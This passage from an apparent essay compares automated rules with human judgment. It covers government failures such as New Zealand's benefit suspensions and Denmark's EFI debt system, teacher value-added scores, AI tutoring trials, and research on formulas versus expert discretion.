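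So an agency can rebuild its headcount in about two years. Rebuilding its ability to collect was harder because EFI had also damaged the records. Creditors had sent in faulty data and the system had added more errors, so collectors could no longer be sure which debts were enforceable. The union, DTS, reported that SKAT was deciding which claims staff should examine by hand and which it should write off. A good collector can sort out a doubtful file given enough time, but can't revive an expired debt. Nobody seems to have measured whether the people SKAT hired became as skilled as those who had left.

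### New Zealand's suspended payments

New Zealand's failure is the most recent. Staff at the Ministry of Social Development used to decide when to review a person's benefit. A law passed in 2025 required a review of certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. The ministry's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025), describes how software would send out a form, renew the benefit if the person confirmed that nothing had changed, and suspend it if the person did not reply in time. Staff would handle the cases where something had changed.

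Officials expected the wider package of automation to save NZ$158 million over five years. The disclosure statement records that the ministry consulted the Privacy Commissioner, who expected human oversight where there was a risk of inaccurate decisions. It also records that nobody outside government was consulted and that nobody had otherwise tested whether the details were workable and complete.

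Two things went wrong in the reviews that began in March 2026. One involved the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people with heating bills. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development had never meant pensioners to lose it for returning a form late, but nobody wrote that exception into the law. When pensioners didn't return the form, the software suspended the winter payment along with other support. The ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that 16,270 pensioners and veterans were affected and were owed up to NZ$301.06 each.

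A staff member noticed on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, and asked why they had stopped for these people. Over the next three months, staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions. Each time, they were told that the system was working as the law required. That was true, and any audit of the software against the law would have confirmed it. The ministry's senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem only on 13 August, according to Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days*.

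The other failure was a backlog. The ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did. Staff could not keep up, and the software suspended payments to people whose completed forms were still waiting to be processed. This affected two overlapping groups: 2,460 people on a main benefit, who were owed NZ$390 on average, and 11,990 people on supplementary support, who were owed NZ$140. The ministry had to go through 51,000 files one at a time to find them.

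The Public Service Association, a trade union, said in *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) that the errors would not have happened if the government had not cut more than 700 roles at the ministry, almost a tenth of the workforce. Two weeks earlier, the union's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) had warned that more automated decisions with less human oversight would lead to mistakes on a larger scale. The ministry names the gap in the law and the wrong forecast as the two main causes. The opposition Labour Party's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026) blames ministers for rushing the bill through without the usual committee hearings, where somebody might have spotted the gap.

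The union's explanation fits the backlog better than it fits the winter payments. By September the ministry had begun about 137,000 reviews. If everyone had replied, the difference between 80% and a third would have been about 64,000 unplanned forms, or some 90 for each of the 700 lost roles. People in those roles could have processed them within weeks if they had been trained and available. But for the winter payments, more staff would not have added the missing exception to the law, and the remaining staff had noticed the effect almost immediately.

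### Lost expertise or lost authority

Experts inside three of these six agencies or their parent departments saw the error and explained it, but failed to stop it. This supports a rival explanation, that the people who understood the problem lacked authority and decision-makers had reasons not to listen. If that fully explains the failures, codification and automation can do great harm even when nobody loses any skill.

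| System | Judgment codified | Check removed | Who saw the error early | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Is a discrepancy a debt? | Compliance officers' inquiries | Government lawyers, then frontline staff | Federal Court case, 2019 |
| MiDAS | Did the claimant lie? | Human decision on fraud | People accused | Human checks restored, 2015 |
| Arkansas | How many hours of care? | Nurses' discretion | People who lost hours | State court, 2018 |
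| Dutch childcare | Has this parent done wrong? | Inquiry before stopping payment | Parents, then a legal coordinator | Courts, press and parliament |
| EFI | Is this debt enforceable? | Collectors' case-by-case checks | National auditors | Tax administration, 2015 |
| New Zealand | Does this benefit need review? | Staff decision to review or suspend | A member of staff | Ministry's leaders, 2026 |

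The Dutch case is the best support for the rival explanation. Palmen had two of the three abilities that make up oversight capacity. She could notice the error and show why it was one, but she could not get the decision changed. Robodebt supports the explanation almost as well, because lawyers had identified the flaw before the software was built. The department also ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, and staff handling those cases still relied on the tax data when people didn't answer. Officials who have to apply a wrong rule will make the same errors as the software, however experienced they are.

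Arkansas also fits this pattern, because the state took away the nurses' authority and a federal agency then hindered efforts to restore it. New Zealand's winter payments fit too, although there the warning seems to have gone no further because nobody connected the individual questions, and there is no sign that leaders chose to ignore it. Automation bias explains little in any of these cases, since the warnings came from people who did not accept the machine's output.

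Money helps to explain why managers resisted. A government that automates to save money often includes the savings in its budget before the system has made any decisions. Restoring the human check then means spending money the government has already counted. Robodebt could not have delivered its savings if an officer had looked into every discrepancy. The Royal Commission also blamed political hostility to people on benefits, which made it easy to disbelieve them.

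The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reflects this diagnosis. Of its 57 recommendations, 29 come from the chapters on budget proposals, government lawyers, the appeals tribunal and the Ombudsman. Only a few concern the skills of frontline staff. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney doubts that even legal reform will be enough, arguing that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

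MiDAS and EFI are better evidence for a loss of capacity. In Michigan, nobody reviewed MiDAS's automatic findings before they went out, so managers had no caseworker warnings to ignore. An agency can lose this kind of attention while its staff are still skilled. But the error rate was high among cases that people did handle, so some of them may have been unable to tell a mistake from a lie, or may not have had time to try. Denmark had to hire staff to do work it had expected EFI to take over. In neither case can the effect of lost skill be separated from the effects of missing staff, bad data and faulty code.

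None of the six cases clearly shows staff gradually losing expertise until nobody could recognise an error. This is to be expected, because errors that nobody notices don't lead to royal commissions, so a list of scandals will always overstate how often somebody noticed. A fairer test would be to audit a random sample of decisions at agencies that have had no scandal and check how many of the errors staff had already reported.

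The compliance officers who objected to Robodebt had investigated discrepancies by hand, and New Zealand's staff had run benefits under the old rules until two months before the first query. In Bainbridge's terms, these agencies still relied on skills that their staff had acquired before automation. Someone who joins New Zealand's ministry in 2035 may have only known a system in which a late form stops a payment, and may see no reason to query it.

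Authority and expertise are also harder to separate than the two explanations suggest. The officials in New Zealand who handled the warning read the law correctly when they answered the queries, but they lacked the expertise to see that the result made no sense for a pensioner in winter. The ministry's review called frontline staff "an early source of insight" into emerging risks, as quoted in News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026).

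The Robodebt commission recommended that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs and that staff have better ways to report problems. A manager who has interviewed claimants is more likely to recognise a serious warning. When an agency removes most of the people who look at individual cases, it hears fewer warnings, which makes each one easier to dismiss as a mistake about a single file.

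## Teaching by script and by score

Unlike most benefit officials, a teacher sees the same people every day and can often tell within minutes whether an explanation has worked. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, teaching should therefore produce more real expertise than benefit decisions do, and codifying teaching could destroy more of that expertise. One way to codify it is the scripted lesson, which fixes what the teacher says and when. Another is the value-added model, which leaves the lesson to the teacher but rates her by comparing her pupils' test scores with the scores a formula predicted.

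### How a value-added score works

A simple value-added model predicts each pupil's test score from the previous year's:

predicted score = a + b × last year's score

Analysts estimate a and b from the results of many pupils, and often add older scores or facts about a pupil's background. A teacher's value added, V, is the average gap between her n pupils' actual and predicted scores:

V = (1/n) × Σ (actual score − predicted score)

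If her 25 pupils score 3 points below prediction on average, V is −3.

Teaching is only one cause of that gap. Pupils also fall ill, lose a friend or guess well on the day. Suppose such events give a single pupil's score a standard deviation of 10 points around the prediction. Averaging over a class of 25 cancels much of this variation, but V still has a standard error of 10/√25, or 2 points. V therefore changes with each year's class even if the teacher does the same thing.

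The school district in Houston, Texas, used a commercial model called EVAAS, which divided each teacher's score by its standard error and sorted the result into five ratings. A result under −2 meant "well below" average, −2 to −1 meant "below", and −1 to 1 meant "no detectable difference". If a teacher's true effect were −3 points every year, with a standard error of 2, her result would average −1.5. By chance alone, she would be rated "well below" in about 31% of years, "below" in 38%, and higher in the other 31%. She would get the same rating two years running about a third of the time.

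Combining three years of data would reduce her standard error to about 1.2 points. But her average result would then be −2.6, and she would be "well below" nearly three-quarters of the time. Her rating depends on how many pupils she has taught as well as on how she teaches. More data can't remove a repeated error. If her school always gives her the pupils whose families are in trouble, and last year's scores don't reflect that trouble, the model will wrongly lower her result every year.

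### Ratings nobody could check

Houston began using the scores in 2011–12, and for two years pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether it met that goal. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

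The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), described how little of EVAAS anyone could check. SAS, which owned EVAAS, treated the formulas and code as trade secrets and did not share them even with the district. The district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

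The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a wrong score. A correction would require it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. Because the model compared teachers with one another, a teacher could verify her score only with the data behind everyone's scores.

The judge let the teachers' case go ahead on whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, because the constitution entitles public employees with protected jobs to enough detail to show that a reason for dismissal is mistaken. The teachers lost on whether a correct score measured good teaching. One of their own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the judge held that governments may use "blunt tools". He did not find that any teacher's rating was wrong.

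The two sides settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district had already dropped EVAAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

A formula ought to be easier to check than a principal's impression, since anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. Houston lost this advantage by buying a formula it wasn't allowed to see. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could cross-examine a principal who had watched her lessons, but she had no comparable way to test the software's calculation.

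The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors bring their ratings of classroom practice into line with the scores. The district denied this, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to treat the question as genuinely disputed. If the teachers were right, the district had disabled its best check on the scores. A supervisor who sees excellent lessons from a low-scoring teacher has a reason to suspect the score, but nobody will learn of her doubts if she has to lower her rating to match.

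SAS promoted the system as a way to help teachers improve, according to *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System* (Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2012). (Amrein-Beardsley later gave evidence for the Houston teachers.) A yearly score is poor feedback because it comes long after most of the lessons it reflects, and a teacher can't tell from it which of them went wrong.

### Scripts in Kenya and elsewhere

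The evidence for scripting is much stronger, at least where teachers have little training. Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools, gave its teachers in Kenya tablets with highly detailed lesson guides and monitored their work daily. It hired people with less education and experience than public-school teachers, paid them less and had them work longer hours. At the time it had more than 400 schools and 100,000 pupils.

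In *Can Education be Standardized?*, Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect of attending Bridge using a large scholarship programme that selected pupils partly at random. After two years, primary pupils had gained 0.89 of a school year more than they would have elsewhere, and pre-primary pupils 1.48 years more. Gray-Lobe and colleagues place these effects in the top 1% of those found for programmes run at scale. They also found improvements in higher-order skills, so the pupils had not simply memorised answers. Business Daily quotes one of the researchers, Isaac Mbiti, as saying that the pupils with the lowest scores gained most.

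But scholarship winners got the whole Bridge package, including the longer hours and daily monitoring, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the scripts. It also didn't test how well Bridge's teachers could teach without a tablet. In GI-ESCR's *Civil society organisations highlight limitations of new study* (2022), several civil society groups worried that governments would use the results to justify for-profit schools and scripted teaching when other remedies for weak schools were well established. That objection is to a policy and doesn't undermine the measured gains.

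Less rigid guides may work better still. In *Effectiveness of Teachers' Guides in the Global South* (2018), Benjamin Piper and colleagues compared 19 projects in 13 countries. Structured guides improved learning, but those that scripted lessons word for word were somewhat less effective than simpler ones. Teachers changed the lessons anyway, and often cut the group work. Like Lipsky's welfare officials, they still had discretion despite detailed instructions, and they didn't always use it well.

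Scripts also seem to work better when skilled people are nearby. In South Africa, Jacobus Cilliers and colleagues gave two groups of teachers the same lesson plans. One group attended central training sessions, while coaches visited the other group in their classrooms. *How to Improve Teaching Practice?* (2020) reports that reading improved about twice as much among pupils of the coached teachers.

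Scripts may do more harm to teachers who are already skilled. *(In)Fidelity* (2006), by Betty Achinstein and Rodney Ogawa, followed two new teachers in California who resisted a scripted reading programme on professional grounds. It warned that these programmes isolate such teachers and drive them out. Two cases can't show how often that happens. A school might accept some departures if its pupils learned more, but the teachers most likely to leave may be the ones best able to tell when the script is wrong.

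So scripts probably made up for teachers' lack of skill in Kenya and got in the way of skilled teachers in California. Their long-term effect on a beginner is harder to guess. After delivering hundreds of well-designed lessons, she might absorb how to design one, much as Polanyi's medical students learn by practising under a teacher, or she might learn only to follow the tablet. Bridge could find out by taking the tablets away for a week and comparing new teachers with those who had used tablets for five years.

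### What teachers add to AI tutors

An AI tutor can respond to each pupil's mistakes, which a script can't do. In four randomized trials reported in 2026, teachers had very different roles.

| Where | The teacher's part | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 schools in Sierra Leone | Planned and led lessons built around the AI | +0.26 after eight weeks of use |
| 18 schools in Tennessee | Supervised practice, with an AI tutor one click away | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
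| 19 universities | Designed an AI tool for their own course | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| One American university | Taught courses with an AI tutor built in | −0.37 |

The effects aren't directly comparable, because the students, tests and periods differed. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

The Sierra Leone trial included 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers set each lesson's goals and wrote the prompts that pairs of pupils started with. They then walked around helping, and led a discussion afterwards. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used the AI. The average combines very different results by year group. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while seventh-graders did slightly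 worse than their peers taught as usual. Pupils already good at mathematics also gained more. Many of the others struggled to read the AI's replies, and one teacher described pupils calling for help "from all angles".

In Tennessee, pupils who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy's practice software in daily small-group sessions, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that gave hints but not answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found gains similar to those from the same software without AI. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

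Having an adult in the room got these pupils to practise but seldom to ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may matter most. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start automatically, which might have some of the same effect without more staff. Practice alone was still good value, at about $15 per pupil per year in schools that already staffed the sessions.

The two university studies found opposite effects. Jing Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026) and found the negative effect. Li, Bray and colleagues found the positive effect in classes totaling 7,200 students, in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). They think their trial succeeded because instructors knew their students and could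 design tools for them, whereas earlier studies had imposed a tool on instructors. For example, the instructors built simulated clients for students to interview and tutors that questioned students before explaining anything.

The trial did not test this explanation, though it is attractive. The comparison classes were waiting to introduce their own AI tools, and no class received a tool that someone else had designed. The instructors had also volunteered and received technical help and regular meetings. Li and colleagues measured learning with exams that students took without AI, whereas Liu and colleagues used final grades.

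Some students may need no human teacher. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors who prepared students for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors planned lessons from each student's mistakes on a first test, with little guidance from the researchers. In Tennessee, the AI could also do the tutoring, but few pupils let it. The two results are consistent, because people preparing for the GRE probably want help more than a 12-year-old in a compulsory remedial session does.

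### When teachers plan and mark with AI

AI can also do work teachers do outside lessons. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes one of the first randomized trials of an AI assistant that helped teachers plan lessons, write materials and give feedback. Pupils whose teachers had the assistant felt less motivated to learn. This effect was strongest among pupils of teachers who had been weaker before the trial, and those pupils also did worse in their final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, thinks teachers may have used the AI "as a crutch" and delegated work they should have done themselves.

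Oreopoulos and Low cite another trial, from 2025, in which human tutors saw an AI's suggestions while working with a pupil. Pupils mastered more topics, and here the least experienced tutors' pupils did improve most, as we might have expected, since scripts apparently helped Bridge's lightly trained teachers most. Those tutors still had to follow the pupil's reasoning and choose what to say. A teacher who asks an AI for a finished lesson plan can skip that thinking. A school chain can also test a script in classrooms before teachers use it, but nobody has tested the AI's plan.

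A teacher who finds the AI useful may also be poorly placed to check it. In Sierra Leone, 12 teachers in the focus groups said they had learned from Gemini. One had always told pupils to "put a zero" and now knew that mathematicians call it a placeholder. Teachers who are learning the subject from an AI will presumably miss some of its mathematical mistakes. The teachers did notice disorder in the lesson. Five said that pupils' tablets showed different questions or answers, and two said that the AI brought in material from outside the lesson. One found pupils working on angles when the class was studying whole numbers, and sent them back to the topic.

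Experts can do more. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils in which experienced tutors checked every message drafted by a Google model before a pupil saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the messages unchanged or with only a character or two altered, and revised the rest. Their pupils did at least as well as those who had human tutors alone. The trial didn't measure how many mistakes the tutors missed, because nobody had planted errors for them to find.

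Noticing a fault is also not enough to fix it. One instructor in the 19-university trial saw that his tool was answering discussion questions it should have left to the students. He had full authority over the tool and rewrote its instructions several times, but it kept answering the questions.

Marking is harder to supervise than planning. A flawed plan may become obvious when a lesson goes badly, but a wrong mark goes unnoticed unless somebody rereads the pupil's work, which uses up the time the AI saved. Marking also shows a teacher what her class has misunderstood. If she sees only the AI's totals, she loses some of the quick feedback that made her an expert. Software can provide part of that feedback. Several of the university instructors, for example, read students' conversations with the AI to find out where the students were getting stuck. To check the marks, a school could have a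 second teacher mark a random sample of the work without seeing the AI's grades, and then compare the two.

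## The case for rules over judgment

If a school had two teachers mark the same essays to check an AI's grades, it might find that the teachers disagreed with each other as much as with the AI. Such inconsistency is one of the oldest arguments for codification. If the result depends on which official handles the case, people with the same claim get different treatment, and some of the decisions must be wrong.

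### Judges who disagree

The best-known evidence comes from American immigration courts, where judges decide whether an applicant for asylum has a well-founded fear of persecution at home. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) compared judges in the same building who heard applicants of the same nationality. Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

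One judge is unlikely to have received all the weak cases. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records, explains why by comparing the courts to a drug trial. If a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, every judge gets an equivalent mix, so any remaining difference in grant rates must come from the judges.

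If each case has a right answer and the two Miami judges heard equivalent mixes of cases, their average error rate is at least 41.5%, whichever of them was right more often. Their grant rates differ by 83 percentage points, so they would have disagreed on at least 83% of the same cases, and one of them would have been wrong each time.

A judge's background also mattered. A chart of the study's results by Pickens (2019), *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*, shows that women granted asylum in 54% of cases and men in 37%. Women who had worked for a non-governmental organisation granted it in 64% of cases, while men who had worked in government or for the immigration authorities did so in about 35%. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues used machine learning to predict 80% of outcomes correctly on the day a case opened,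 from little more than the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Of these two, only nationality can be a good reason for a different result, because some countries are more dangerous than others.

Decisions on disability benefits vary similarly. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Social Security Disability* (2017) that a typical claimant's chance of success on appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points, depending on the judge.

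Making judges more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* found that judges within the Houston and Miami courts differed less from one another than judges in some other large courts did, but judges who all refused the same deserving applicants would also be consistent. Schoenholtz and colleagues proposed better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas.

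Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* compares the asylum courts with disability adjudication, where several attempts at reform had already gone badly. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration singled out the judges who granted the most claims and reviewed their decisions. The judges' association sued, and in 1984 a federal court criticised the atmosphere of tension and unfairness that this focus on grant rates had created. A judge can meet a grant-rate target by refusing more people without getting better at deciding whom to refuse.

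### Why simple formulas predict well

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished collecting facts about a person from combining them into a prediction. A psychiatrist may be the best person to notice that a patient is withdrawn. But once that observation is recorded, somebody has to combine it with the others, either by thinking the case over or by using a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in essentially all of them the formula did at least as well.

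In one of these studies, in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everyone.

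In a 1941 study, a formula predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by combining 30 ratings of the kind psychiatrists already made, some of them highly subjective. Across 343 patients, the formula was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%, even though the staff had the advantage of also judging how well the treatment had worked.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the main later review, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl had earlier counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 with roughly equal results and 8 that favoured the expert. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula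 used, and their experience made little difference.

An equation that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 helps to explain these results:

r = G·R·S + C·√(1 − R²)·√(1 − S²)

Here r is the correlation between an official's predictions and what happens. R is the correlation that the best simple formula achieves using the recorded facts. S measures how consistently the official weighs those facts, and G measures how closely her weights match the best ones. C is positive if she also responds to something useful that the formula misses, so tacit knowledge would show up there.

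For an official with R = 0.6, S = 0.7, G = 0.9 and no extra knowledge, r is only 0.38. A formula that copied her weights and applied them consistently would reach 0.54, and the best formula would reach 0.6. She would need a C of about 0.39 to match the best formula. An official can therefore beat a formula, but she has to know a good deal that it leaves out, because she must also make up for her inconsistency.

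This research supports how Australia's aged-care tool works, where a nurse rates each item and software combines the ratings. But Meehl's argument depends on comparing predictions with outcomes, and a formula that nobody has tested this way could be consistently wrong.

Formulas also do badly at predicting some rare events. The review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that such models rated as low risk more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide. That doesn't show that clinicians do better. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted which of about 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. The clinicians were right 63% of the time and a statistical model was right 67% of the time, a difference that could easily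 be due to chance. The clinicians did not detectably improve as they treated more patients.

A common reply is that professionals can use both rules and judgment. Grove and Meehl object that this doesn't help when the two disagree, since a college can't both admit and reject an applicant. But an official can use a score to decide what to ask about, as the Colorado child protection teams seem to have done. This differs from letting her overrule the score whenever she feels sure.

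### Rules that people can check

A person who loses under a written rule can read it, check whether the official had the right facts and argue that the rule is unlawful. If she wins that argument, everyone else in her position can benefit. The courts could reject Robodebt's averaging as a method because the department had applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

Tacit judgment is harder to challenge than a written rule. A judge who refuses 95% of applicants can give a plausible reason in each case, and an appeal court that sees only one case may find nothing wrong. The pattern shows only when somebody compares the judge with colleagues who heard similar cases. Tacit judgment can also hide corruption. An official who is free to approve or refuse an application can take a bribe to approve it, and the record may show only that she found the applicant convincing.

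A secret formula, like the one that rated Houston's teachers, is no easier for outsiders to contest than a hunch.

### How Social Security found its judges' errors

The Social Security Administration later had more success using codification to oversee its own staff. About 1,500 of its judges hear appeals from people refused disability benefits, which are worth around $270,000 over a lifetime to a typical successful claimant. Under the law, eligibility depends on whether a medical condition prevents someone from doing substantial work. The agency turned this test into five questions in a fixed order, including whether the condition is severe and whether the person could still do a previous job.

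Staff at the Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' decisions, once analysed cases mainly in free-form notes. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how council members drew the agency's policy as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision, then built an electronic form around it to record the reasons for sending a case back to a judge.

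Counting errors across thousands of notes would have been slow, but staff could easily count the coded reasons. They made heat maps, tables that use darker colours for more frequent errors, and compared hearing offices. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that skipped some required steps and usually, but not always, produced an acceptable decision. The office used the results to train adjudicators. It also found unclear policies and made hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance.

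In 2015 Kurt Glaze, an agency lawyer with an interest in computer science, proposed software called Insight. It reads a draft or finished decision and flags about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, if a judge cites a regulation for people of a certain age, Insight can compare it with the claimant's date of birth in the agency's records. The fixed order of the five questions helps, because the software can predict where each finding will appear in the text.

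A person decides each claim, the Insight software flags possible mistakes, and a person considers whether each flag is right. Insight does not recommend what to do about an error. Staff who review appeals have used it since late 2017, and staff who prepare judges' decisions have used it since late 2018. This arrangement is close to the one that researchers simulated for American food benefits, but a working agency uses it.

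The agency's internal studies associated Insight with better decisions and faster work. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations have been limited, and two of them had a stake in the project because Glaze created the software and Gerald Ray helped run the appeals office. They also report that wide differences between judges have persisted. Insight couldn't be expected to remove these, since two judges can believe different accounts of the same person's pain and both write decisions that follow every policy.

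The project depended on expertise that a more heavily automated agency might have lost. The office recruited lawyers who also knew statistics or computer science, and had them decide cases while they developed ideas for the software. Experienced staff labelled the software's training examples. The office also cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. The shorter training time could reflect better teaching or a narrower job, and we can't tell which from productivity figures.

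### What discretion is worth

Economists working in India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Ghana have studied what governments gain or lose by giving officials more freedom. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator had too few staff to visit every factory as often as the rules required, so inspectors chose which ones to visit. Researchers tested what would happen if the regulator had more resources but less choice. Their sample was 960 heavily polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials. They put 481 of the plants in a treatment group, where each could expect about three visits a year, and allocated the added visits at random.

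*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that more than doubled the number of inspections but raised compliance only slightly. Random visits caught fewer extreme polluters than visits the regulator chose. When the regulator made its own choices, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

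The threefold effect is large, but it comes from a model built on the experiment, and it compares discretion with a lottery. A formula could also send inspectors to the dirtiest plants. It might even target them better, since Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor.

The same four economists viewed discretion less favorably in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), also set in Gujarat. Plants had been choosing and paying the private auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. The fixed procedure worked better because plants had been free to choose auditors who would give them favorable reports.

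*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, reports an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that tested the effect of trusting officials who spend public money. It involved about 600 officers in 26 districts who bought ordinary supplies such as paper and printer toner. Government accountants normally had to approve the paperwork before a supplier could be paid. The researchers gave some officers more autonomy, some a bonus for good performance, some both and some neither. Officers with more autonomy received cash they could spend without prior approval, and the accountants could demand only the documents on a fixed list.

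Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect, except where the accountants didn't hold up approvals. An officer who wants a bonus still can't get a better price if the supplier expects to wait months for payment.

This result favors discretion over one kind of rule, but the fixed list of documents was also a rule. It took discretion away from the accountants and so gave more to the officers. A government that wants to free its frontline staff may need stricter rules for their supervisors. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *Autonomy*, also recommends rigorous audits after the purchase. These are feasible for printer toner because an auditor can compare prices.

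The evidence from Nigeria covers more varied work but can't establish cause and effect. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined engineers' independent assessments of 4,700 public projects with a survey of management in the civil service. In the 2013 version of the paper, which covered 63 organisations, completion rates were 18% higher where autonomy was one standard deviation higher, and 14% lower where the use of incentives and monitoring was one standard deviation higher.

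The International Growth Centre (IGC) reported in 2014 that the link between autonomy and completed projects was stronger in organisations where more officials said they had seen corruption, which is where we might expect autonomy to be most dangerous. In a study of 3,600 projects in Ghana, *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams also found that more projects were completed where officials had more autonomy, and fewer where there was more monitoring.

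Nobody assigned autonomy at random in either country. Managers may give more freedom to staff who are already competent, and may monitor projects because those projects are in trouble. Punjab's experiment makes it more plausible that autonomy caused some of the difference. But an engineer changing the plan for a well uses a different skill from an official deciding whether to believe Ada.

### When rules win and when judgment does

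Rules and formulas do best when future cases resemble past ones. Parole boards see the same few facts in most cases, and counting those facts can be more accurate than an expert's judgment, even when each fact is a weak predictor. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition include useful feedback, and an official who doesn't get it won't learn much that the formula leaves out. If the cases change quickly, an official may notice before anyone has data for a new formula.

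The case for rules also depends on whether anyone can measure the result. If the aim is to predict who will find a job, an agency can test officials against a formula and use whichever predicts better. But a measurable result can also be a reason to give officials more freedom, as in Punjab, where auditors could check the prices later. When nobody can measure the result, the government may still prefer a rule because it treats people alike.

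Unusual cases can outweigh a rule's advantage in ordinary ones. If a share p of cases is unusual, a rule saves d in each ordinary case by being more consistent, and it causes an extra loss L in each unusual case, the rule is better when:

(1 − p)·d > p·L

If 1% of cases are unusual and the rule saves $20 in each ordinary one, the rule is better than judgment as long as the extra loss in each unusual case is below $1,980. The loss from a late parking refund will usually be below that, but the loss from a wrongly refused asylum claim won't be, because the applicant may be killed.

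Meehl recognised the problem and gave a famous example. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, officials see such exceptions far too often. A rule would keep most of its consistency if officials could depart from it only for a rare and decisive fact that they had to write down and somebody else could check.

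Finally, a government has to consider how far it can trust the officials involved, including those who check their work. Gujarat's auditors needed tighter rules because the plants that paid them wanted false readings. Punjab's buyers did better with looser rules because the accountants who supervised them were causing part of the problem.

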